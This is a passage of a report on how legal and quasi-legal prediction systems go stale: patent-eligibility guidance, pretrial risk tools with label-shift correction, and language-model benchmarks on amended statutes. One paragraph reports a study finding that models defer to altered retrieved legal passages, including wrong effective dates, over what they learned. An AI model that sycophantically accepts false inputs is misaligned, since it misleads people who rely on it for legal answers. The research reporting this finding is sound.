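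A larger change followed in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a case about a way of training a machine learning model on new tasks without losing what it had learned from earlier ones. An appeals panel at the office overturned a section 101 rejection in September 2025, and in November the office made the decision a binding precedent. *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added the decision to the manual on 5 December, with immediate effect. The memorandum told examiners not to dismiss parts of a claim as generic computer components without considering whether they improve the technology. It also described the additions as "not intended to announce any new USPTO practice or procedure".

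Yet Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) reported in February that the US patent office had recently treated AI inventions more favourably than it had in years. If that is right, an operator who cut the training record only when the office announced a new practice would have missed the change. The change has at least four plausible dates between August and December 2025. Toole and Pairolero's method could test these dates by comparing machine learning applications filed before August 2025 with applications in fields such as textiles.

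The evidence in patent application files is changing too. Since December 2025 the office has encouraged applicants to submit separate declarations (SMEDs) with evidence that their inventions are eligible. *USPTO Updates Its SMED Guidance* (Rogitz, 2026) covers a revised memorandum on these declarations, dated 30 April 2026, and the office intends to keep updating its advice. A model trained on older files will have seen few such declarations and little of how examiners weigh them.

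None of this changes the test that courts apply. In July 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee heard witnesses argue for and against reforming eligibility law (McDermott, 2026, *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns*). On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to how the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, decides eligibility (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*). The office's guidance doesn't bind judges, so they can strike down a patent that an examiner granted correctly under the current manual. A model trained on examiners' recent decisions would help a company decide whether to apply for a patent, but could mislead one deciding whether to sue over a patent it holds.

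## Bail reform in the United States: predictions from the system being replaced

After *Alice*, the same patent application could get a different decision. Bail reform changes decisions too, but it can also change what happens afterwards. A defendant who gets a text message reminder about a court date is more likely to turn up, so a model trained on data from before the reminders began will overestimate the risk of releasing that person.

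American judges usually decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. They often set money bail, a sum the defendant must put up to go home. People who can't afford it stay in jail, although no court has convicted them. Many states have tried to base the decision on risk instead of money. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson count at least 20 laws in 14 states from 2012 onwards that deal with statistical risk tools.

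### From a score to a recommendation

A pretrial risk tool estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or get arrested again before trial. Courts call either one a pretrial failure. Most tools are simple. The one Kentucky used from March 2011 to mid-2013, reproduced in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), had twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, past misdemeanor convictions added 2 and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. A defendant with all three scored 11, which counted as moderate risk (6 to 13 points). If the same defendant also lacked both a verified local address (2 points) and means of support (1 point), the score rose to 14, which counted as high risk. Judges heard the risk level but not the points.

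The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), funded by the foundation now called Arnold Ventures, is a more widely used tool. Its designers derived the weights for its nine factors from about 750,000 cases in some 300 jurisdictions. It scores a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and can also flag a risk of violence.

A decision table then turns the scores into advice. In New Jersey's original table, a defendant with risk scores of 4 for new crimes and 3 for missing court got "pretrial monitoring level 2", which meant one visit and one phone call a month, plus a curfew or travel restrictions. Officials have to decide how much risk calls for a curfew and how much calls for jail, because the statistics can't determine what goes in each cell.

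### Zombie predictions

Koepke and Robinson use the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts that reproduce the outcomes of a bail system that is being reformed. A tool learns failure rates from a time when nobody reminded people of court dates and many sat in jail until they could pay bail. Reforms then make failure less common, but the tool keeps forecasting the old rates. As a result, the decision table puts people under stricter conditions than they need, which can cause more failures. A single mother who needed only a phone reminder may miss court after struggling with a curfew and monthly visits. Her failure then enters the records as evidence that the forecast was right, which is a form of lock-in.

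There is good evidence that reforms can change behavior. In a New York City experiment, simple text reminders cut missed court dates by 21%, and more informative ones cut them by 26%. In Jefferson County, Colorado, 92% of defendants whom callers reached came to court, compared with 73% of those they didn't reach, but people who answer the phone may be more reliable anyway. Jail also seems to raise the risk of rearrest. Koepke and Robinson cite an estimate that if Harris County, Texas, had released everyone given the lowest bail, $500, between 2008 and 2013, it would have prevented 1,600 felonies and 2,400 misdemeanors.

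The evidence that tools overestimate risk for this reason is weaker. Koepke and Robinson compare the projections for a Colorado tool with later results in two counties.

| Share who missed court | Level 1 (lowest risk) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (highest risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected | 5% | 15% | 23% | 49% |
| Denver, 2013 | 7% | 11% | 16% | 20% |
| Denver, 2014 | 5% | 14% | 16% | 23% |
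| Mesa County, 2014 | 7% | 9% | 13% | 15% |

Reminders alone can't explain the gap at level 4, because a 26% cut would lower 49% to about 36%, not 20%. Failures at level 1 didn't fall at all, although a general improvement should have lowered them too. The pattern seems to arise at least partly because the tool separates people by risk less well outside the sample its designers fitted it to. Colorado's reform also became law only in May 2013, so some of that year's results predate it. Rearrests in Denver fit the zombie argument better, because they were less than half the projected rate at every level.

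The gap between the PSA's highest and lowest scores for missing court also narrowed, though less. In the original data, 40% of people with the highest score and 10% of people with the lowest missed court. In places that later tested the tool, the rates were 30% and 12%. Koepke and Robinson predicted in their March 2018 draft that old data "will lead" to overestimates. In the abstract of a later version, they wrote that it "may", which fits the evidence better.

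### Cook County's violence flag

Cook County, which includes Chicago, adopted the PSA in 2015, and in September 2017 its chief judge told judges to avoid money bail whenever possible. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* examines the court's data for the next 15 months. Fewer than 1% of released defendants with the violence flag were charged with a new violent crime, which The Appeal says is less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's training documents. Among people with the highest score for new crimes of any kind, 24% faced new charges, compared with 55% in the original data.

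Some of the gap may arise because the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The original figures count rearrests, while the Cook County figures count charges, and not every arrest leads to a charge. More than half of the "high risk" defendants in Cook County never left jail before their cases ended, and judges presumably released the ones who worried them least. Most of those who did get out had to pay at least $2,000 or wear an electronic monitor.

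Reform doesn't shift every forecast in the same direction, and other places that use the PSA got very different results. In Kentucky, 3% of released defendants with the violence flag were arrested for a violent crime. In New Jersey, which had almost stopped using money bail, the figure for the highest risk category was 14%. A New Jersey court official suggested that release rates might explain part of the difference, since his state released 96% of defendants. But Cook County released 84% and Kentucky only 69%, so if release rates alone explained the difference, Cook County should have had more violence than Kentucky.

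The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Chief Judge Evans releases bail reform report* compares the 15 months before the order with the 15 months after it and concludes that releasing more people did not increase the threat to public safety. This finding supports the policy, but it doesn't test the forecast for each score.

### Newer checks on the same tool

Koepke and Robinson want courts to keep comparing forecasts with recent local outcomes, and more places now do so. The UNM Institute for Social Research's 2025 *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* found that 51.5% of defendants with the highest score for missing court did so, well above the original 40%. About 40% of those with the highest score for new crimes failed on that measure, well below the original 55%. A New Mexico judge who relied on the original figures would have underestimated the risk of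 missed court dates and overestimated the risk of new crimes, so no single correction could fix both errors.

A recently published study can rely on old data. The Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) found that the risk of a new crime rose with the score, mostly in even steps, but its arrests date from January 2016 to January 2020. On 18 September 2023, Illinois became the first state to abolish cash bail (Illinois Supreme Court, 2023), so the study tested the tool under rules that no longer apply. Cook County still gives judges PSA scores, according to the Coalition to End Money Bond (June 2026).

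### Estimating the new failure rate before outcomes arrive

A court that has just changed its rules has no outcomes to check yet. If the change is a label shift, the court can estimate the new failure rate from the scores of new defendants alone.

Suppose a tool flags 60% of the people who later fail and 20% of everyone else, and 30% of defendants fail. It then flags 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32% of them. A drug-diversion program now takes many of the people who would have failed out of the court's caseload, and the flagged share drops to 24%. If the tool still flags 60% of future failures and 20% of the rest, the new base rate is

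(24% − 20%) / (60% − 20%) = 10%

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this calculation to any number of outcomes and call it Black Box Shift Estimation. The operator first records how the tool's predictions matched real outcomes on old cases that played no part in its training. These shares form a confusion matrix, C. Here 18% of old defendants were flagged and failed, 14% were flagged and didn't fail, 12% failed without a flag, and 56% did neither. Let μ be the new shares of flagged and unflagged defendants, and let w hold the ratio of the new base rate to the old one for each outcome. Then

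μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ

With μ at 24% and 76%, w is 1/3 for failing and 9/7 for not failing. The operator can retrain the tool, counting each old failure as 1/3 of a case and each old success as 9/7. It is quicker to multiply each defendant's old odds of failing by (1/3)/(9/7), or about 0.26, the same Bayes rescaling the lender could use.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a flag | 32% | 24% |
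| Estimated base rate of failure | 30% | 10% |
| Risk for a flagged defendant | 56% | 25% |
| Risk for an unflagged defendant | 18% | 5% |

The tool can be biased or inaccurate, as long as C has an inverse, which here means that the tool flags future failures at a different rate from everyone else. Each outcome that occurs now must also have occurred in the old records. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the truth as cases accumulate, but a weak tool needs many more cases. With 1,000 new defendants, the standard error here is about 3.4 percentage points, even if the 60% and 20% flagging rates are exact. If the tool flagged 60% of failures and 50% of the rest, the standard error would be about 16 points.

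An older method uses each defendant's probability instead of a yes-or-no flag. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published it in 2002 as an application of expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The operator starts with the old base rate. In the expectation step, the operator rescales everyone's probability to fit the current guess at the base rate:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

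Here π is the old base rate and π′ is the current guess. The maximization step uses the average of the rescaled probabilities as the next guess. In the example, the guesses start at 30%, 26.9% and 24.4%, reach 15% after ten rounds, and settle at 10%. The likelihood of the new scores under the assumed model never decreases from one round to the next.

This method can get more out of a detailed score than out of a single flag, but it needs calibrated probabilities. Of the defendants in the old cases whom the tool gave a 30% risk, about 30% should have failed. Suppose the tool gives flagged defendants a 70% risk when their true risk is 56%, and nothing else is wrong. The method then moves its estimate of the base rate from 30% to about 49%, even if no shift has occurred. The operator should therefore first correct the probabilities on held-out old cases. Black Box Shift Estimation doesn't have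 this problem, because the confusion matrix records the tool's actual performance, including its errors.

Base rates may also keep changing, as when a county introduces reminders one courtroom at a time. An operator can repeat the estimate on a trailing window of recent defendants, though Lipton and colleagues note the usual trade-off over window length. If a court assesses 500 people a month, a window of 4,000 has half the sampling error of a window of 1,000, but its average case is four months old instead of one. Alternatively, the operator can keep a running estimate and move it slightly towards each new batch's result. Lipton and colleagues also suggest testing whether the tool's outputs have changed before making a correction, since correcting for a shift that never happened can make the tool worse.

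### Where the correction fails

Lipton and colleagues developed their method with diseases in mind, where the outcome causes the features. A missed court date next month can't cause a conviction from five years ago, so there is less reason to expect the features typical of failure to stay the same.

The method works poorly for reminders, the reform that the zombie argument relies on most. Reminders don't change a defendant's age or criminal record, so the tool in the example still flags 32% of defendants. If reminders halve the failures among both flagged and unflagged people, the true base rate falls from 30% to 15% and a flagged person's risk falls from 56% to 28%. The estimator still gives 30% and 56%. It is wrong because the group that doesn't fail now includes many people who would have failed without a reminder, so the tool flags 27% of that group instead of 20%.

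Lipton and colleagues propose checking the label-shift assumption by reweighting the old cases and testing whether their features then match those of the new ones. In the reminder example they match perfectly, so the correction passes the check even though it is wrong. A method that uses only features cannot detect a change that doesn't affect them.

New release rules can produce the opposite error. Suppose judges begin to release more flagged defendants, until they make up 40% of releases. The estimator gives a base rate of 50%. If a flagged person is as risky as before, the real rate is 0.4 × 56% + 0.6 × 18%, or 33%. This is covariate shift, so the old forecasts needed no correction.

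The Denver figures show how large the error can be. The tool's designers expected 31% of defendants to fall in the top two risk levels, but in 2013 51% of Denver's defendants did. If we treat defendants in those levels as flagged, the formula gives a base rate for missed court dates of about 94%. The actual rates at each level imply a base rate of about 14%, assuming released defendants had the same mix of levels as everyone assessed.

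The more reliable remedy is to wait for some outcomes. With about 200 flagged releases, the court could measure a 28% failure rate to within roughly 6 points either way. It would learn nothing about people it still held in jail, and the cases could take many months to finish.

### Kentucky changed the threshold and kept the forecast

A court with an accurate forecast of a defendant's risk must still decide how much risk to accept. Kentucky's 2011 reform separates the two questions unusually well. In June of that year, a new law recommended no money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores, but left the scoring unchanged. About 90% of defendants had such scores, while judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. The legislature was therefore asking judges to accept much more risk than before. In an earlier draft of the study described next, Albright (2024)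 calculates that a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases that got the new recommendation with high-risk cases that got none. Decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this may have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the law required them to consider them. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased these decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off.

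The explanation Albright favors is blame. In a simplified version of the model, a judge sets money bail when

p × (cost of a failure) > d × (cost of a detention)

where p is the chance that the defendant fails if released and d is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail. Suppose d is a half and the judge regards a failure as 2.5 times as costly as a detention. The judge then sets bail when the risk is above 20%. If the recommendation lets the legislature take half the blame for a failure, the threshold rises to 40%. A defendant with a 25% risk now goes home, although the forecast hasn't changed.

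Megan Stevenson's study of the same law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed how they set bail at first but gradually returned to their old habits. Koepke and Robinson quote her finding that the reform brought "only a trivial increase in pretrial release", along with more missed court dates and pretrial crime. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose 4 points, from 63% to 67%. Full compliance with the recommendations would have raised it 37 points. The median judge overruled the recommendation about two thirds of the time.

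Kentucky's bail decisions changed suddenly in June 2011 and then gradually reverted. A system trained to copy those decisions and regularly retrained would have followed the judges back toward their earlier practice, even though the law still recommended release. Correcting the base rate wouldn't have helped, because the legislature had changed what the law recommended, not the forecast.

### How much risk justifies detention

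Label-shift correction multiplies every defendant's odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. A decision table based on score levels, like Kentucky's and New Jersey's, will give the same advice after the correction unless someone redraws it. But under a rule such as "detain anyone with a risk above 40%", the correction in the worked example would change the advice for every flagged defendant, because their risk falls from 56% to 25%. Officials need to know which kind of rule they have to tell whether a better forecast could reduce the number of people in jail.

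An advocate told Koepke and Robinson that when he asked court officials what "high risk" meant in their jurisdiction, many admitted they didn't know and others guessed it meant a chance above 50%. Sandra Mayson, a law professor whose work The Appeal describes, points out that the US Supreme Court has never said how much risk justifies detention. She proposes using the same standard for defendants as for people who haven't been accused of a crime. If a 3% risk of violence wouldn't justify locking up a member of the public, it wouldn't justify holding a defendant either. By that standard, Kentucky's violence flag could not support detention on its own, however well calibrated it was.

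Governments can also lower the threshold for detention. New Jersey's attorney general revised the state's guidance so that prosecutors would seek detention at lower PSA scores, which did not require refitting the tool.

Illinois has changed what judges must assess as well as the threshold. Prosecutors there must now petition for detention, and can do so only for certain charges. The Coalition to End Money Bond's glossary defines "willful flight", a term in the new rules, as intentional conduct to avoid prosecution. The PSA's score for missing court is based on records that don't distinguish people who fled from people who forgot the date. Recalibrating it would give Illinois judges a more accurate estimate of how many defendants will miss court, but not of how many will try to escape trial. To estimate the latter, someone would have to review the old cases and separate the two groups.

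## Predicting judgments when the law has been amended

Illinois courts still use a risk tool fitted to cases from before the state abolished cash bail. Court judgments also go out of date as training data, because each one applies the statutes in force at the time and legislatures keep amending them. An amendment has a published text and a date, so a system could in principle look up which version governs a case. Most systems that researchers have tested don't do this, and those that do can still use the wrong date.

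### How fast the record ages

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared the law cited in 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the law as it stood on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited section had changed or disappeared. The share was 67% at the Supreme Court, whose decisions in the study go back to 1935, and 23% at a specialised appeal court whose decisions start in 2016.

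A decision that cites amended law might still come out the same way today. A decision counts toward the 50.7% if even one of the sections it cites has changed, and many amendments only reword a section. The benchmark that Akarajaradwong and colleagues built from these decisions includes 759 questions on amended law, and the amendment changed the relevant rule in 428 of them (56%). If that share holds for the whole archive, roughly 35% of the decisions rely on a rule that has since changed or no longer exists. Even this estimate may be too high, since a legislature that repeals an act often carries some of its rules into the next one.

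Most tests of legal AI systems don't adequately account for changes in the law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 tests from 19 jurisdictions. In 44, the reference answers cite statutes, but only 10 tests date every question and only 9 record which version of the statute an answer relies on. A German and a Chinese test in the audit, both discussed below, do grade a system on the version it used, although Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that none of the 53 does.

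### Testing on later cases

Researchers usually test a prediction model on a random sample of the cases they have collected, so the training and test cases come from the same years. An operator, however, needs predictions for later cases. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system for the European Court of Human Rights that predicted violations from the words and phrases in each case. Its accuracy averaged 75% across nine articles of the human rights convention, where guessing would score 50%. When it was trained only on older cases and tested on later ones, its accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%.

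The later tests covered three articles, on which the system had averaged 77% accuracy when cases from different years were mixed. Cutting the mixed training set to the size of the older one hardly lowered that accuracy, so having fewer training cases explains little of the drop. It may explain more of the drop after a ten-year gap, which left only 112 training cases on torture and ill-treatment instead of 356.

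The judges had changed too, and a version of the system that received only their surnames was right 65% of the time. The judge from the accused country always takes part, so the surnames also reveal which country is accused. The result therefore doesn't prove that outcomes depend on which judges hear the case.

Most studies of this kind use a description of the facts that the court wrote after it had decided the case. Medvedeva and colleagues compared predictions based on these descriptions with predictions based on summaries that the court sends to the accused government, often years before the judgment. They used the F-score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it finds. A perfect model scores 1. On cases decided in 2019, one model trained on earlier years scored 0.92 with the final descriptions and 0.64 with the early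 summaries.

On 2020 cases, the same kind of model scored 0.56 with the final descriptions and 0.60 with the summaries. Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain the drop from 0.92. They found no unusual change in the length of the texts, the vocabulary or the mix of countries. A change in the court's standard is an unlikely cause, because both tests use the same cases and outcomes, so it should have lowered both scores. The court may have changed how it wrote up the facts in a way these checks missed. An operator who had only the first set of scores could easily have mistaken this for a change in the law.

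### Ukrainian decisions from three periods

Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, used 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: before the war (2008–2013), after Russia annexed Crimea (2014–2021), and since the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). Ovcharov trained the language model XLM-RoBERTa on each period to predict from the facts whether the court granted a claim, granted part of it or dismissed it, and tested it on all three periods. The table gives F-scores, averaged over the three outcomes and multiplied by 100.

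| Period used for training | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

The headline result is the fall along the top row, from 67.2 to 46.9, a loss of 20.3 points. But the newest cases are harder for every model, including the one trained on them, which scores only 60.3. The loss therefore has two parts:

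67.2 − 46.9 = (67.2 − 60.3) + (60.3 − 46.9) = 6.9 + 13.4

Training on old decisions accounts for about 13.4 points of the loss, because the other 6.9 remain even when the model is trained on new ones. By the same calculation, it accounts for 18.1 of the 27.2 points lost by a larger version of the model.

Even the 13.4 points reflect more than changes in the law. Martial law changed procedural deadlines, and the war disrupted courts in parts of the country. People presumably sued over different things, and judges may have written differently. No court decided the same case under the law of two periods, so the study can't separate these causes. Ovcharov also gave the three outcomes equal shares in the two later periods. As in the Harvard patent study, this hides any change in how often courts granted claims.

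The scores in the first column are almost the same, so training on the newest decisions did not hurt performance on the oldest cases. Ovcharov suggests that new statutes add to the old legal vocabulary without replacing it. Recent decisions would then contain most of the old terms, while old decisions would lack the new ones. The pre-war cases may also be easy to predict.

An earlier, much simpler classifier based only on word frequencies did better than the language models, scoring 86.5, 83.7 and 69.3 when trained and tested within each period. It uses the full text, while XLM-RoBERTa is limited to 512 word fragments. Ovcharov suggests that the simpler classifier picks up phrases that reveal the outcome. If so, part of the apparent drift could come from changes in courts' stock phrases.

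The word counter lost 27.9 points between the oldest and newest periods. If that loss is measured from 86.5, the word counter trained on pre-war data scored 58.6 on the newest cases, close to the neural model's 60.3 with up-to-date training. This comparison casts doubt on Ovcharov's conclusion that the date of the training data matters more than the choice of model.

### Changing the statute and keeping the facts

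Judgments under a new statute take years to accumulate, so *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests models without waiting for them. It divides articles of law into six parts, including who can commit an offence, what the person must do and what sentence follows. A revision can widen or narrow an article's scope, add or remove a condition, or change the sentence. Combining the parts with these changes gives 31 types of revision.

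Han and colleagues had no rulings to check a model's predictions against, so they tested whether its predictions before and after a revision were logically consistent with the change in the law. Suppose a law punishes anyone who sells unlicensed medicine, and an amendment limits the offense to pharmacists. A shopkeeper who sold some should be guilty under the old text and not guilty under the new one, while a pharmacist who did the same should be guilty under both.

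The five models Han and colleagues tested were reliable when the outcome should have stayed the same, but struggled when it should have changed. Large language models adapted better than the others only when the revision changed the defendant's sentence. A model that ignored amendments would pass every test where the outcome stays the same, so passing them is little evidence that a model took the new text into account. All the models did better when a revision was explicit than when it made the same change in less direct words, which the researchers take as a sign that the models may be matching keywords.

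### Language models and recent amendments

People often ask large language models about the law without supplying legal text, because the models have already learned from so much of it. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked three chatbots 60 questions on Indian contract law. Ten of the questions concerned specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract, and 2018 amendments that removed much of judges' discretion over when to grant it. GPT-5.2 got 7 of these right, compared with 8 to 10 in each of the five other groups of ten questions.

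This is weak evidence that the amendment caused the errors. GPT-5.2 got 46 of the other 50 questions right, and if all 60 had been equally hard, chance alone would produce at least 3 errors in the last 10 about one time in 12. John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments in the training data outweigh the newer statute, but they say their test can't establish this. At least one error did not come from the old rule. Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach, when the amended act requires 30 days' notice.

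John and colleagues asked the chatbots for a confidence score from 1 to 10 with each answer, but the scores gave little warning of mistakes. All 19 of Meta AI's wrong answers came with a 9 or a 10. The prompt told the chatbots to answer like a Supreme Court judge, which may have encouraged high scores.

*Asking For An Old Friend*, a German study by Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), isolates the effect of amendments better. The researchers had a language model write questions whose answers depend on which version of a statute applies, and legal experts accepted 312 of the 697. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter on 1 January 2025.

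Without access to any legal text, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the 115 questions about amendments that came after its training data ended, but its reasoning was fully correct on none of them. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, and random guessing would get about half of those right. GPT-5.1 probably did worse than that because it applied the old rule, which leads to the wrong answer on these questions.

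### Older cases under newer law

A system that always applies the newest rule will also get some cases wrong, because courts generally judge a dispute by the law that applied when the relevant events happened, which may be years before the judgment. China replaced several older statutes with a single Civil Code in 2021, but a court ruling in 2023 on a loan guarantee from 2016 may still have to apply the earlier law.

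Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 Chinese judgments from 2022–2024, half decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. They gave nine language models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied. The score for each case is

(provisions where the model picks the right version) / (all provisions picked by the court or the model)

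If the court relied on three provisions, and the model cites two of them in the right version plus an irrelevant one, it scores 2/4, or 50%. Every model scored above 70% on cases under the new Code and below 25% on cases under the old statutes. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors came from citing the Code where an older statute applied.

The models could usually recognize the law they failed to apply. When shown a provision on its own, they correctly identified whether it came from the Code or an older statute 88–100% of the time. A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the new law applied to them raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 24% to 42%, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from 1% to 11%. Scores on these cases would also rise if the reminder just made a model choose the old law more often, so an operator should check that it doesn't cause new errors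 on recent cases.

The bias is greatest soon after a reform. Suppose a new code covers only events after 1 January 2021, and disputes take between one and five years to reach judgment, with the delays spread evenly across that range. In mid-2023, 62.5% of judgments would still concern events from before the change. A system that scored 75% on new-law cases and 20% on old-law cases would average about 41%. By 2026 all the judgments would fall under the new code and the average would be 75%, even though the system hadn't improved.

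In *CALRK-Bench*, a Korean test, Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) found a similar bias even when the question described the legal change. They asked models when the events and the trial must have taken place for a court to reach a given result. GPT-5, on a low reasoning setting, answered 75% correctly when the result followed the new rule and 43% when it followed the old one. Guessing would score 25%. Only 8 of the 100 questions involved an amended statute, and the rest involved constitutional rulings or changes of precedent.

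Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured how using the wrong version of a law affects a model's answers when the model already has the right section. They gave 13 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) the facts of Thai cases and the sections the court had relied on, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand today. Other language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the rubric for Thailand's bar examination.

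| Change to the cited law since the decision | Points lost by reading today's text |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| Amended | 0.25 |
| – wording only | 0.00 |
| – rule changed | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 0.79 |

In one case, a woman died in Thailand without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed her old-age payment. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because siblings were not on the list of heirs. A 2015 amendment added siblings, so a model given the current text wrongly predicted that the sister would receive the money. Repeals reduce accuracy more than amendments do, because the current statute book has no text for the section the court applied.

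The losses look small on a ten-point scale, partly because many of the models reason poorly about Thai law whichever text they get. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13 models, lost 1.35 points on repealed law. The wrong text harmed the models' reasoning more than their verdicts. Giving them the right text raised their agreement with the court from 57.6% to 59.2% on amended law and from 53.9% to 58.4% on repealed law.

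An operator cleaning up old training records could keep decisions that cite a law whose wording has changed but whose effect has not. The operator would have to read the amendments to identify these decisions, because the size of an edit is only a rough guide to whether it changed the law's effect. One amendment to Thailand's Bankruptcy Act replaced "the two preceding sections" with the number of a single section, and some buyers lost their protection. An amendment to the marital property rule replaced "the man and the woman" with gender-neutral words but kept the equal split.

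### Retraining in date order

Ovcharov updated a model by training it on the three Ukrainian periods one after another. Trained in date order, it scored 71.2 on the oldest cases and 59.7 on the newest. The model trained only on the newest period scored 69.3 and 60.3, so nearly all the benefit came from the recent decisions, and the earlier stages added perhaps two points on old cases. When Ovcharov reversed the order, the score on the newest cases fell from 59.5 after the first stage to 45.2 after the last, slightly below that of a model never trained on that period. These figures come from only one or two runs each, but they suggest that an operator who adds a newly digitised batch of old judgments should not train on it last.

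Retraining also has to wait for judgments, as with patent decisions. If a statute applies only to later events, the first judgments under it may take a year or more, and they will come mostly from the disputes that are resolved fastest.

### Looking up the rule in force

A system can use the text of an amendment as soon as the legislature publishes it. Prior and colleagues built a system that finds the date in a question and keeps only the versions of the law that were valid on that date. The language model names the statute, the system retrieves the relevant sections, and the model answers from them. The researchers tried choosing sections by their similarity to the question and from the statute's table of contents. The results table shows how often the models reached the right outcome on questions about a single provision, with a range where the two methods' results differ.

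| Model and type of question | No legal text | Web search | Retrieval by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, law newer than its training data | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law newer than its training data | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| GPT-5.2, older law | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, older law | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

The first column may understate how well the models can answer without legal texts. The prompt restricted them to the legal texts provided, and in this condition there were none, so Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 25 of the 113 questions. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between web search and retrieval.

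With web search, answers to questions about older law scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the events took place after late October 2014 than when they took place before. In the other conditions the difference was about 0.05 and not statistically significant. Prior and colleagues attribute the gap to search engines, which tend to return the current version of a statute even when the question is about an old one. They call their evidence for a bias in the models themselves mixed, whereas Huang and colleagues found a strong bias without any search.

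Retrieval helped less in the Thai study, where the models had to search the whole statute book. Searching the law as it stood on the day of the decision, instead of today's law, raised scores by 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law, about half the gain from giving the models the right text directly. The search succeeded only 48% of the time in finding the sections the court had relied on, up from 40% with today's law, and some models hardly used the search.

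A system that relies on retrieved text also inherits any errors in its database. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models passages of EU law with altered details, such as effective dates. The models tended to follow the altered passages even when they conflicted with what the models had learned in training, and larger models were more likely to do so. If a database lists the wrong starting date for an amendment, a capable model probably won't correct it.

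### Which date counts

Prior and colleagues wrote their questions so that the date in the text was the one that mattered. A real case file may give dates for the contract, the breach, the lawsuit and the hearing, and which one matters depends on the law. For patent applications after *Alice*, the date that mattered was that of the examiner's decision. In the Chinese guarantee case, the date of the guarantee probably matters more than the date of the judgment.

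The Thai system filters by the date of the decision, which works when a legislature changes the law after the court has ruled. But in some of the benchmark's cases, the court applied a statute that had already been repealed, and a strict filter on the decision date would remove that statute's text.

A new law can also apply to events that happened before it took effect. Huang and colleagues note that Chinese courts may apply the Civil Code to older disputes where the previous law had a gap, or where the Code better protects the parties' rights. In those cases, filtering provisions by the date of the events would remove the right one. It would be safer to retrieve both versions, along with the rules on when each applies, and have the model or a lawyer choose.

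Sometimes the current text still contains the old rule. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) gives the example of Germany's minimum numbers of operations for hospitals. The current rules still list the minimum for complex pancreatic surgery as 10 in 2022 and 2023 and 15 in 2024. Language models wrote programs to apply these rules, and in the years when a threshold changed, programs based on the current text scored the same as programs based on the text from the right date. The models seemed to have learned the thresholds already, so we can't tell from this example how much retrieval by date would help elsewhere.

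### New readings of the same text

Courts can change the law by reading the same words differently, as the US Supreme Court did in *Alice* and as the European Court of Human Rights does when it openly lets its reading of the convention evolve. A database of statute versions can't capture this, because a search by date would return the same text for cases before and after the change.

Language models have trouble recognising when courts have changed their interpretation of a law, even when the resulting shift in decisions is described to them. In another part of the Korean test, Jung and colleagues described a shift in how courts decided an issue and asked for the cause. Gemini 3 Flash, on a low reasoning setting, was right 91% of the time when the legislature had changed the text or the text had lost its legal force, but only 45% of the time when the courts had changed their interpretation.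 There were fewer than 30 questions of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain.

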